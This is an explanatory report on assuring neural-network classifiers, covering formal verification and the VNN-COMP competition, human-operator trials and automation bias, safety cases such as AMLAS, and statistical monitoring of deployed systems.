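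Branch-and-bound recovers the missing precision by dividing the problem into pieces and calculating a bound for each. If the verifier splits the range of x₂ into equal parts, the lowest bound over all the parts improves:

| Parts | Width of each part | Margin is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With eight parts, the bound is positive everywhere and the proof is complete. In practice, the verifier would keep splitting only the parts it had not yet proved.

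Linear bound propagation can save most of this work by carrying formulas such as x₁ − x₂ through the network instead of bare ranges. Here x₂ cancels out, so the method finds the true minimum of 0.1 without any splitting. Its bounds are looser for neurons whose input could be positive or negative. If that input lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight line above ReLU rises from 0 to 1. At an input of zero, the line allows an output of 0.5, although the real output is 0. The verifier can remove this gap by treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases, but 30 such neurons can produce up to 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion.

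No proof exists if an allowed disturbance can change the label. With disturbances of up to 0.3, for example, the input (0.7, 0) gives a margin of −0.1, so the label changes. Such an input is a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network. Given enough time, a verifier will either complete the proof or find a counterexample. If it runs out of time first, the result is inconclusive.

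### From 300 neurons to 138 million weights

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier designed for networks with ReLU neurons. They applied it to 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, another tool, Neurify, proved safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons the following year.

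Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The tools ran on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Three tools settled all 186 problems about the collision-avoidance networks, where the limit was just under two minutes.

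The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled about 95 percent of the roughly 2,700 problems in the main track. However, 1,080 of those came from a single set with very small networks, so the results for individual sets are more informative:

| Problem set | Weights in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
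|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small photographs, transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Full-size photographs | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers, a newer design with more complicated steps between layers, were harder to verify than networks about 50 times their size. The largest network looks easy to verify partly because some of its problems allowed changes to only one or a few pixels. If a supplier advertises proofs for a network with 138 million weights, the buyer should ask how many pixels could change, and by how much.

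The percentages don't apply to ordinary photographs either. The organisers of the sets with small photographs had removed the easiest cases, which makes the tools look worse. But the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed all three of those sets, so it may have known better than its rivals what to expect.

The traffic-sign networks' accuracy on test images did not indicate how they would perform in the worst case. The three networks classified between 82 and 96 percent of German test signs correctly. Kaulen and colleagues' 45 problems allowed every pixel to change by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels, and α,β-CROWN found a change that altered the label in 43 of them. These networks use weights of only +1 and −1 to save memory and power, so other networks might do better.

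### When the proof itself is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs that make them claim false proofs. One problem set in the competition tests for this with 50 cases in which the designers hid a counterexample, so any claimed proof must be false. The winner found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and claimed proofs for 12 of the others. CORA, which came fourth, found none and claimed 18 proofs. The winner's team designed this set too, but the proofs claimed by the other tools are false regardless.

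Most verification methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. The competition's organisers found counterexamples that changed the label on one machine but narrowly failed to do so on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing a discrepancy of one millionth.

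| Tool | Wrong results, no tolerance | Wrong results, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox samples inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, a method its author describes as unsound. It is a search tool, and treating its unsuccessful searches as proofs led to 437 errors. NNV came first on the 100-class photographs under the strict rule, with 190 claimed proofs out of 200. Under the other rule, 19 of those claims counted as wrong, and NNV came last.

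A team that relies on a proof should run a second verifier built by different people, and use an ordinary search to look for counterexamples. It should also verify the final network, after any rounding of the weights.

### Writing down what to prove

A verifier needs a precise statement of the property, and most tools accept one written in the VNN-LIB language, alongside a file that contains the network, usually in ONNX format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists serious faults in the first version of the language. It had no exact grammar, so tools came to accept incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output. It also gave users no way to state whether numbers were exact or rounded, and it did not define what a statement meant mathematically, so two correct tools could give different answers to the same question.

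Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025. It fixes the grammar and the meaning. Users must now declare the type of number, such as 32-bit or 64-bit. They can also refer to several networks at once, which would let the factory ask whether a compressed network ever disagrees with the original within some range of inputs. Roy and colleagues checked the definitions for consistency with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

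ONNX still has no formal definition of what its networks compute. VNN-LIB 2.0 works around this by listing what any network format must supply, so that each ONNX release can fill in the details. An assessor should record which versions of VNN-LIB and ONNX a proof used. The ranking of the tools may also change after the next competition, which *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced for July 2026 in Lisbon.

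The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the wider process of assessing robustness. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a 2023 International Standard, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods. A buyer can cite it to require an orderly process, but must still specify the size of the disturbance and the share of test images for which robustness must be proved.

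### Where a team can check every input

Collision avoidance has an advantage over image recognition because engineers can list its inputs and already know the right answers. An earlier optimisation produced a table of the best advice for every combination of distance, angle and time on a grid. The table is too big for today's aircraft computers, so researchers train networks to reproduce it in less memory.

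Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, made such networks safe by checking every point on the input grid. For horizontal manoeuvres they used 40 networks, each with 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 possible inputs. They compared the networks' advice with the original table for every input and stored the right answer in a second, small table wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system would look in the small table first and use the network only if it found no entry. The combination gives the right advice at every point on the grid, however inaccurate the networks are.

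The networks in the best designs were right for at least 97 percent of inputs. The complete system took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times less for vertical ones. The networks were trained and tested on the same data. This does no harm here, because the data contain every input on the grid and the networks are meant to memorise them, but it would be a serious mistake for a face or vehicle classifier.

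The guarantee covers only the points on the grid, but real aircraft also pass through states between them. An earlier version of the method divided a simplified problem into 304,000 boxes. A verifier tried to prove that the network's advice was right throughout each box, and the system stored the original answers for boxes where the proof failed. That gives a stronger guarantee but takes much more computation. A system that checks only the grid points needs a rule for states between them, such as rounding to the nearest point, and a separate argument that the rule is safe.

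None of this works for pictures of tanks. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels. Even a computer with unlimited power would have no table of correct answers to check against, because nobody can write down which of those images show a tank. A verifier can instead start from a photograph that a person has labelled and prove something about the images close to it.

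### What a proof about pixels covers

A typical proof shows that the network will keep the same label for one photograph if no pixel changes by more than, say, one brightness level. The proof covers every change within that limit, including any that an attacker might devise. Testing could not cover them all, because if each of 10,000 pixels can get brighter, get darker or stay the same, there are about 10⁴⁷⁷¹ combinations.

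A verifier can prove that a network's label is stable even when the label is wrong. If the network mistakes a hay truck for a launcher, the proof can show that it will make the same mistake under every small disturbance. A team should therefore count a proof only when the network labels the original input correctly.

Ordinary changes in the scene also tend to fall outside the limit. If a dark truck (brightness 50) stands on a pale road (brightness 180), moving the truck sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along its edge by 130 levels. A proof that covers changes of up to one level per pixel doesn't cover that movement, fog, a new viewing angle or a different truck.

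Some researchers define the disturbance in physical terms instead. One set of test cases in the 2025 competition checked whether a network would still recognise indoor objects if the camera moved slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples for five, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A camera above a conveyor belt may well move more than that.

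Proofs become more useful when a team combines them with the sampling methods used for ordinary tests. Suppose that the factory photographs 1,000 cracked discs, independent of one another and new to the network. The network rejects 985 of them. For 930 of those, a verifier proves that no change of up to one brightness level per pixel could make the disc pass. The results support two claims, each with 95 percent confidence:

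| Claim about cracked discs like those sampled | Discs counted against it | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses the disc as photographed | 15 | 2.3% |
| Some change of up to one level per pixel could make the network miss it | 70 | 8.5% |

The second limit is probably too high, because some of the 55 discs without a proof may be safe and the verifier may have run out of time before proving it. A longer run could lower the limit. The factory would still have to photograph discs through a dirty lens before claiming anything about discs photographed that way.

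## Testing the operator and the network together

Testers can't predict how well an operator and a network will perform together from separate tests of each. If a network labels a hay truck "hostile", the operator can prevent harm by looking at the truck and ignoring the label. Laws and policies often rely on this kind of check. EU law requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches, and US weapons policy calls for human judgment over the use of force.

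### What a human check removes and what it adds

Suppose again that the drone passes 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers, and that its network flags 19 launchers and about 20 of the 980 harmless vehicles. In a separate test without the network, operators mistook 1 percent of harmless vehicles for launchers. Multiplying the two false alarm rates, 2 percent and 1 percent, gives one false alarm in 5,000 harmless vehicles, but this is correct only if operators also mistake 1 percent of the harmless vehicles that the network flags.

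The real rate is likely to be much higher. The harmless vehicles that the network flags tend to look like launchers, so unaided operators might also mistake a quarter of them, which makes 5 false alarms. Operators who see the network's label may accept it even when they would otherwise have identified the vehicle correctly. If they accept 40 percent of the wrong labels, there are 8 false alarms, or 0.8 percent of harmless vehicles, which is 40 times the multiplied estimate.

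Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong label, or to overlook a launcher because the network did not label it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Operators who overrule labels will also overrule some correct ones. Let f be the network's false alarm rate and m its miss rate, a the share of wrong labels that operators accept, and r the share of right labels that they overrule. If operators look only at vehicles with labels, then

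combined false alarm rate = f × a

combined miss rate = m + (1 − m) × r

If operators overrule 10 percent of correct labels, the combined miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5 percent, almost three times the network's own 5 percent. To meet the 0.1 percent limit on false alarms, operators could accept no more than 5 percent of the wrong labels.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. Patriot classified targets using criteria that people had programmed into it, not a neural network. But the battery's crew were in much the same position as the drone operator. They had a label from a machine, little time, and not much to check the label against.

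The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

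A symbol on the crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot's screens show the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, and an icon gives a crew little idea of how strong the evidence is. The battery also sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the airmen didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

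Patriot's criteria already included the lack of an IFF reply, so the silence added no new evidence, though it may have looked like confirmation. The crew needed information that the classifier hadn't used, such as a wider picture of the air traffic. But their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery.

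The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

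The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that during the campaign in which the accident happened, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low false alarm rate could produce a disaster. The encrypted IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, so a realistic trial could have included an aircraft that failed to reply. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

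*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes another Patriot accident, which happened despite an added human step. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. A rehearsal with the real switches and spoken commands might have exposed the misunderstanding.

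### Designing a trial

An operational test is a test of the whole system with typical users in realistic conditions. For the drone, it might go like this:

1. Recruit people who will do the job in service, and give them the training they would normally get.
2. Collect scenes with known correct answers, including vehicles that the network labels wrongly and launchers that it misses.
3. Show each scene to some operators with the network's output and to others without it. Assign the scenes at random, and don't show anyone the same scene twice.
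4. Reproduce a normal shift, with the usual number of video feeds, interruptions and time limits. Include some failures, such as a lost radio link.
5. Record every decision and how long it took.
6. Calculate the share of wrong labels that operators accepted and the share of right ones that they overruled. Compare these decisions with those of unaided operators on the same vehicles.

The comparison in step 6 separates the effect of the label from the difficulty of the scene. If operators who see the label mistake 40 percent of the lookalike trucks for launchers, and operators who don't see it mistake 25 percent, the label accounts for 15 percentage points of the error rate.

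Testers often have to seed the test with wrong outputs to get enough of them. They should use the network's own mistakes where they can. Almost every operator will reject the label "launcher" on a small red car, for example, so seeding that error makes the human check look better than it is. Testers also need to seed missing labels, because operators who have learned to look only at boxes may never notice a launcher without one.

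The proportion of wrong labels in a trial can also affect its results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A trial with many wrong labels could therefore make operators more alert and underestimate automation bias. For the same reason, operators should know no more about the network's errors than they would in service.

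Keeping wrong labels rare requires a larger trial. Suppose a better network gets one label in 20 wrong. To observe 100 decisions about wrong labels, the team needs 2,000 labels. With 20 operators, each judges 100 labels, five of them wrong. Some people are more trusting than others, so one operator's five decisions are correlated, much like video frames of the same vehicle. If the correlation ρ is 0.2, the 100 decisions give about as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 56, independent ones. If operators accept 40 of the 100 wrong labels, the 95 percent range for the true rate at which they accept wrong labels is about 27 to 53 percent.

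Showing that operators accept no more than 5 percent of wrong labels would take 59 independent decisions without a mistake. The safest way to get independent decisions is to recruit 59 operators and count each one's decision on a single wrong label, which the testers choose in advance.

### Experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with some of the aircraft's features obscured and only 7 or 10 seconds per round.

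In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then revise their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They randomised whether the advice was right. In control rounds, participants received no advice and could not revise their answers.

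Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

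The 23 percent includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, so it is not a rate of automation bias. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer when a well-tested system disagrees. Because nobody in the control rounds could revise an answer, the experiment doesn't show how often people would have changed their minds anyway.

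In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer for themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the survey group.

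These rates probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. With only two possible answers, a participant whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice, so could not switch to it. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the real rounds were equally good, cadets gave up about 11 percent of their right answers after wrong advice (8.3 / 0.77), and the public about 35 percent.

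The cadets' training may explain some of the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later than the general public sample, came from one country's army rather than from nine countries, and had volunteered from a group of 529. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but couldn't account for everything that distinguishes cadets from other young people.

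The study also reports that both groups rejected right advice about 45 percent of the time, which it counts as algorithm aversion. This figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to change it. In the public group, the study counts 718 of the 1,592 easier rounds with AI advice as aversion. Only about half of the 1,592 would have had right advice, so 718 real refusals would mean that people refused right advice around 90 percent of the time. Testers who ask for a first answer should calculate both rates only from cases where that answer differs from the network's.

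The cadets changed 6.5 percent of their answers after advice from the AI and 6.1 percent after advice from the human analyst, so the source made little difference. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Exaggerating how well a network has been tested could therefore make its errors more dangerous. A second human reviewer who knows the first one's verdict will probably tend to follow it, so two reviewers should work separately if their agreement is to be treated as strong evidence.

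Participants in both experiments gave an answer before they received any advice, whereas a drone operator usually sees the box and the label first. Wrong labels could therefore sway operators more than they swayed the participants. A team could hide the label until the operator has made a first judgment, and use the trial to test whether the improvement is worth the delay. Neither experiment measured how often people overlook something because the system raised no alarm.

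### When police treat a lead as evidence

British police rely on the operator and the investigating officer to catch wrong matches from a face search. Police leaders have said they are confident that training and established practice protect the public from the software's bias.

In November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported that these checks sometimes fail. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found that some investigators mistook search results for evidence and others did too little to corroborate possible matches. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

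Training seems to be part of the problem. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, audited police use of facial recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO called for better training and for forces to make sure staff understand their roles.

More results will need checking if forces search more often. In 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Many of the extra searches may be for people who aren't in the database, and any candidate that such a search returns is wrong.

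An inspection can find that a check has failed, but a trial better measures how often it fails. Testers could seed an operator's normal work with searches for volunteers who are absent from the database, and count how many wrong candidates the operator passes to an investigator. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software alone, at a threshold of 0.8, 9.9 percent of searches for absent Black women returned a false candidate. If operators passed on a tenth of those, about 1 percent of such searches would put an innocent woman under suspicion; if they passed on half, about 5 percent would. The testers should report results separately for each demographic group, because operators may find some faces harder to compare than others.

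A second set of cases could test the investigators. Each file would contain a wrong candidate and some other evidence, and the testers would record whether the investigator proposed an arrest and what enquiries came first. In the wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, that McConvey reported in October 2026, police took a candidate match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. Such a trial might have given early warning of this practice.

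Some further evidence is not independent of the search. If officers show a witness the candidate's photograph and the witness says the candidate looks like the offender, the officers have learned little, because the software chose that person for looking like the offender. A phone record or receipt that places the candidate in another town is a much better check.

### Speed, and the errors people make alone

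At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled military decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern is understandable because so few people now do this work. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

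A reasonable reply is that people without aids also make mistakes, and sometimes reject a machine that is right. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues state that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system. So it isn't enough to show that operators with a network make errors. The trial must also show how many they would make without it. For the drone, the results might be:

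| | Harmless vehicles flagged | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2% | 5% |
| Operator alone | 1% | 30% |
| Operator and network | 0.8% | 14.5% |

In this invented case, operators do better with the network than without it on both measures, although they still exceed the 0.1 percent limit on false alarms. The network alone misses fewer launchers but flags more than twice as many harmless vehicles.

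The advantage may disappear when operators work faster. Suppose the operators in the table had 30 seconds for each label, and with five seconds they accept 80 percent of the wrong labels instead of 40. The combined false alarm rate then rises to 1.6 percent, which is higher than the operators' rate when working alone at their normal pace. The team should repeat the trial at several speeds, and include the minimum time per label and the maximum number of labels per hour in the operating conditions.

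## Deciding on release and watching the system in use

Suppose the brake-disc maker's network missed 15 of 1,000 new cracked discs. The upper limit on its miss rate is then 2.3 percent, and the maker needs it to be no more than 1.7 percent. Most of the other results look good, the production manager wants to start using the camera, and someone has to decide whether to allow it.

An assurance case, which many industries call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Kapusta and colleagues start every case with the top-level claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks for as long as it is in service. Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the developer divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

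### A short case for the brake-disc camera

The maker's top claim might be:

> At the threshold fixed for release, the camera and air jet on this production line will let through so few cracked discs that no more than one a year fails on the road.

The operating conditions are the four listed types of disc, the current camera and lamps, a lens cleaned every day, and a belt speed of up to one disc a second.

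| Sub-claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test discs resemble the line's output. | 1,000 cracked discs from ten months of production, labelled by X-ray; none also in the training data | The maker began buying from a second foundry last month. |
| The network misses at most 1.7% of cracked discs. | 15 misses in 1,000 | The upper limit is 2.3%. |
| Small disturbances rarely cause a miss. | Proofs for 930 discs, covering changes of one brightness level; blur tests up to two pixels | Nobody has tested an oily lens. |
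| The air jet removes every disc that the network rejects. | 5,000 trial rejections without a failure | Air pressure drops when other machines start. |
| One in twenty cracked discs fails on the road. | Warranty records for an older disc | The new disc is thinner. |

The 2.3 percent limit directly challenges the claim about misses, while the second foundry makes the old test results less relevant, though still valid. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) calls the first kind of challenge a rebuttal and the second, which weakens the link between evidence and claim, an undercutting. He also advises keeping the argument about risk separate from supporting material such as the X-ray staff's qualifications, because cases that mix them become long and hard to follow.

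### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such a case while the network is still in development. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through it with a network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car:

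1. Scoping. The team starts from the hazards of the whole car and derives what the network must do. It must detect a stop sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. Requirements. The team turns these into measures that suit a network. The example uses a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, which combines misses, false detections and errors of position in one figure. The network must reach it in stated amounts of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
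3. Data. The team checks that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example's photographs come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have.
4. Learning. The team trains candidate networks, selects one, and logs the reason for each choice.
5. Verification. The team tests the network on data kept separate from development, with extra difficult cases, and adds proofs where it can. For instance, it finds how thick the fog must be before the network falls below 0.90.
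6. Deployment. The team tests the network on the car's own equipment and plans how to monitor it.

At each stage, the team fills in a template for part of the safety argument, and it may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. The full process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians.

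The second stage needs care because a network could get better at placing signs and worse at finding them, and still score 0.90. Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that a network meeting the combined figure also meets all three original limits, but it seems simpler to test those limits as well. Their open questions include which precise safety measures to choose and how to keep the evidence valid once the system is in use. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the disc maker would need another method for the air jet.

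Published studies show that teams can apply AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. A comparison of systems built with and without it would be stronger evidence.

### Arguing towards the wanted conclusion

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturers had spent four years writing its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the case left 40 percent of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed.

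Haddon-Cave called such cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers set out to show that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, suggested that safety cases may do harm beyond their cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the objections but accept confirmation bias as a credible one.

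This could happen at the factory. Someone who wants the camera running might report the miss rate as 1.5 percent, below the limit, and leave out the confidence limit. Someone else might decide that four of the missed cracks were too fine to count. Each step sounds reasonable, and the final document would record that the network passed.

An independent assessor is one remedy, but only if the assessor examines the substance of the work. Haddon-Cave complained that audits tended to look at the process instead. An assessor of the disc camera should pick some of the test discs, rerun part of the test, and be free to recommend against release. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that outside reviewers usually appear only now and then, mostly near the end, when a redesign is expensive.

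The developers should therefore record evidence against their own claims from the start. *Assurance 2.0* also describes a counter-case, an argument that the top claim is false. An engineer assigned to argue that the camera will cause more than one failure a year would start with the 2.3 percent and the second foundry.

Hawkins gives five ways to deal with a doubt. The team can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, provide evidence that justifies more confidence, rely on an operating procedure, or monitor for the problem. The maker could test the second foundry's discs or keep them off this line. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed each doubt or accepted that it remains. As *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends, the team should keep dismissed doubts on file with their severity and the reason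 for dismissal, so that a reviewer can reopen one if circumstances change. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to make a weak case look rigorous.

Despite the flaws in the Nimrod's safety case, Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and have front-line staff help write them.

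### Release, restrict, advise or refuse

The evidence doesn't support releasing the camera as the only check for cracks. The maker has three other choices.

The maker could release the camera for narrower conditions. Suppose that 12 of the 15 misses were among 200 discs photographed more than four hours after the last lens cleaning. The network missed only 3 of the other 800, which gives an upper limit of about 1 percent on the miss rate. However, the team noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and if it checks enough factors, one will probably seem responsible by chance. It should confirm the result on fresh cracked discs photographed through a clean lens. About 370 would be enough if the network missed no more than two. The maker would also need a way to enforce the cleaning, such as a belt that stops four hours after the last one.

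Another choice is advisory use, in which inspectors still examine every disc and the network's output is only a second opinion. This saves little labour at first, but it shows the maker how the network performs on the production line. If inspectors examined only the rejected discs, they would never find a crack that the network had missed. Users may still treat the advice as final, as some British investigators did with face search, so the approval should state what they must do before acting on it.

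The maker should refuse release if the misses follow no pattern and nobody else will inspect the discs. The developers can still use the case to see which sub-claim failed and by how much.

Whichever option the maker chooses, it should record who decided, the version of the network, the threshold, the conditions, the remaining doubts and a review date. Under Kapusta and colleagues' framework, approval lasts only while the system stays within its scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks.

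### Watching inputs and scores

The easiest things to monitor are those that can be checked without knowing the correct answers. One is input drift, a gradual change in what the network receives. The factory can measure the brightness and sharpness of every photograph and compare each day's figures with those of the test set. A drone could use the function that Christensen and colleagues derived from recorded flights. If the function's value for the current height and visibility fell below the cut-off, the display would show no label. Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of this method because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and operating conditions.

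The distribution of scores is also worth plotting. Suppose that 4 percent of discs normally score between 0.3 and 0.7, and one morning 12 percent do. A lamp may have failed, or the foundry may have delivered a bad batch, so someone has to find the cause. Steady scores are much less informative, because a network can stay confident when it is wrong, as the Air Force recogniser did.

Users may also notice problems that none of these figures cover. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer in which a new hazard emerged once it was in use. The system could correctly classify a case as cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The team had to revise its hazard analysis, although such a case would still count as correct in a table of misses and false alarms.

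### How many errors should raise an alarm

To measure the error rate itself, people have to check a random sample of the network's decisions. Suppose that the factory accepts a false alarm rate of 2 percent and inspectors re-examine 500 randomly chosen sound discs a week. They should expect 500 × 0.02 = 10 wrongly rejected discs. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 3.1

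A common rule is to raise an alarm when errors reach three standard deviations above the expected number. Here that is 19.4, so 20 or more errors in a week raise an alarm. If nothing has changed, this will happen in about 0.3 percent of weeks, or about once in six years.

If the true rate doubles to 4 percent, the expected number of errors is 20, exactly at the alarm level. Each week then has only about a 53 percent chance of raising the alarm. Adding up four weeks before checking makes smaller changes easier to detect. With 2,000 discs, the same rule sets the alarm at 59 errors:

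| True error rate | Alarm in any one week | Alarm in at least one of four weeks | Alarm on the four-week total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 12% | 41% | 57% |
| 4% | 53% | 95% | over 99% |

The factory can use both rules, since the weekly one may catch a large change sooner, but using both will cause slightly more false alarms.

Random audits rarely find cracked discs that the network missed. The factory makes about 23,000 discs a week, of which 23 are cracked. At a miss rate of 1.7 percent, a cracked disc gets through about every two and a half weeks, and auditing 500 random discs a week would find one roughly every two years. The factory should instead send marked discs with known cracks down the belt and count how many the network rejects. This tests whether the camera and network still detect familiar cracks, but it can't reveal a new kind of crack, so the factory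 should also X-ray some discs that the network passed with scores just below the threshold.

An alarm helps only if someone can act on it. Hawkins notes that the operator may have to restrict or halt the system while engineers assess a problem. The factory should decide in advance who can stop the camera and keep enough trained inspectors to take over.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some suppliers offer a second program meant to flag images unlike the training data. Researchers usually grade these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 50 percent is no better than guessing, and 100 percent is perfect.

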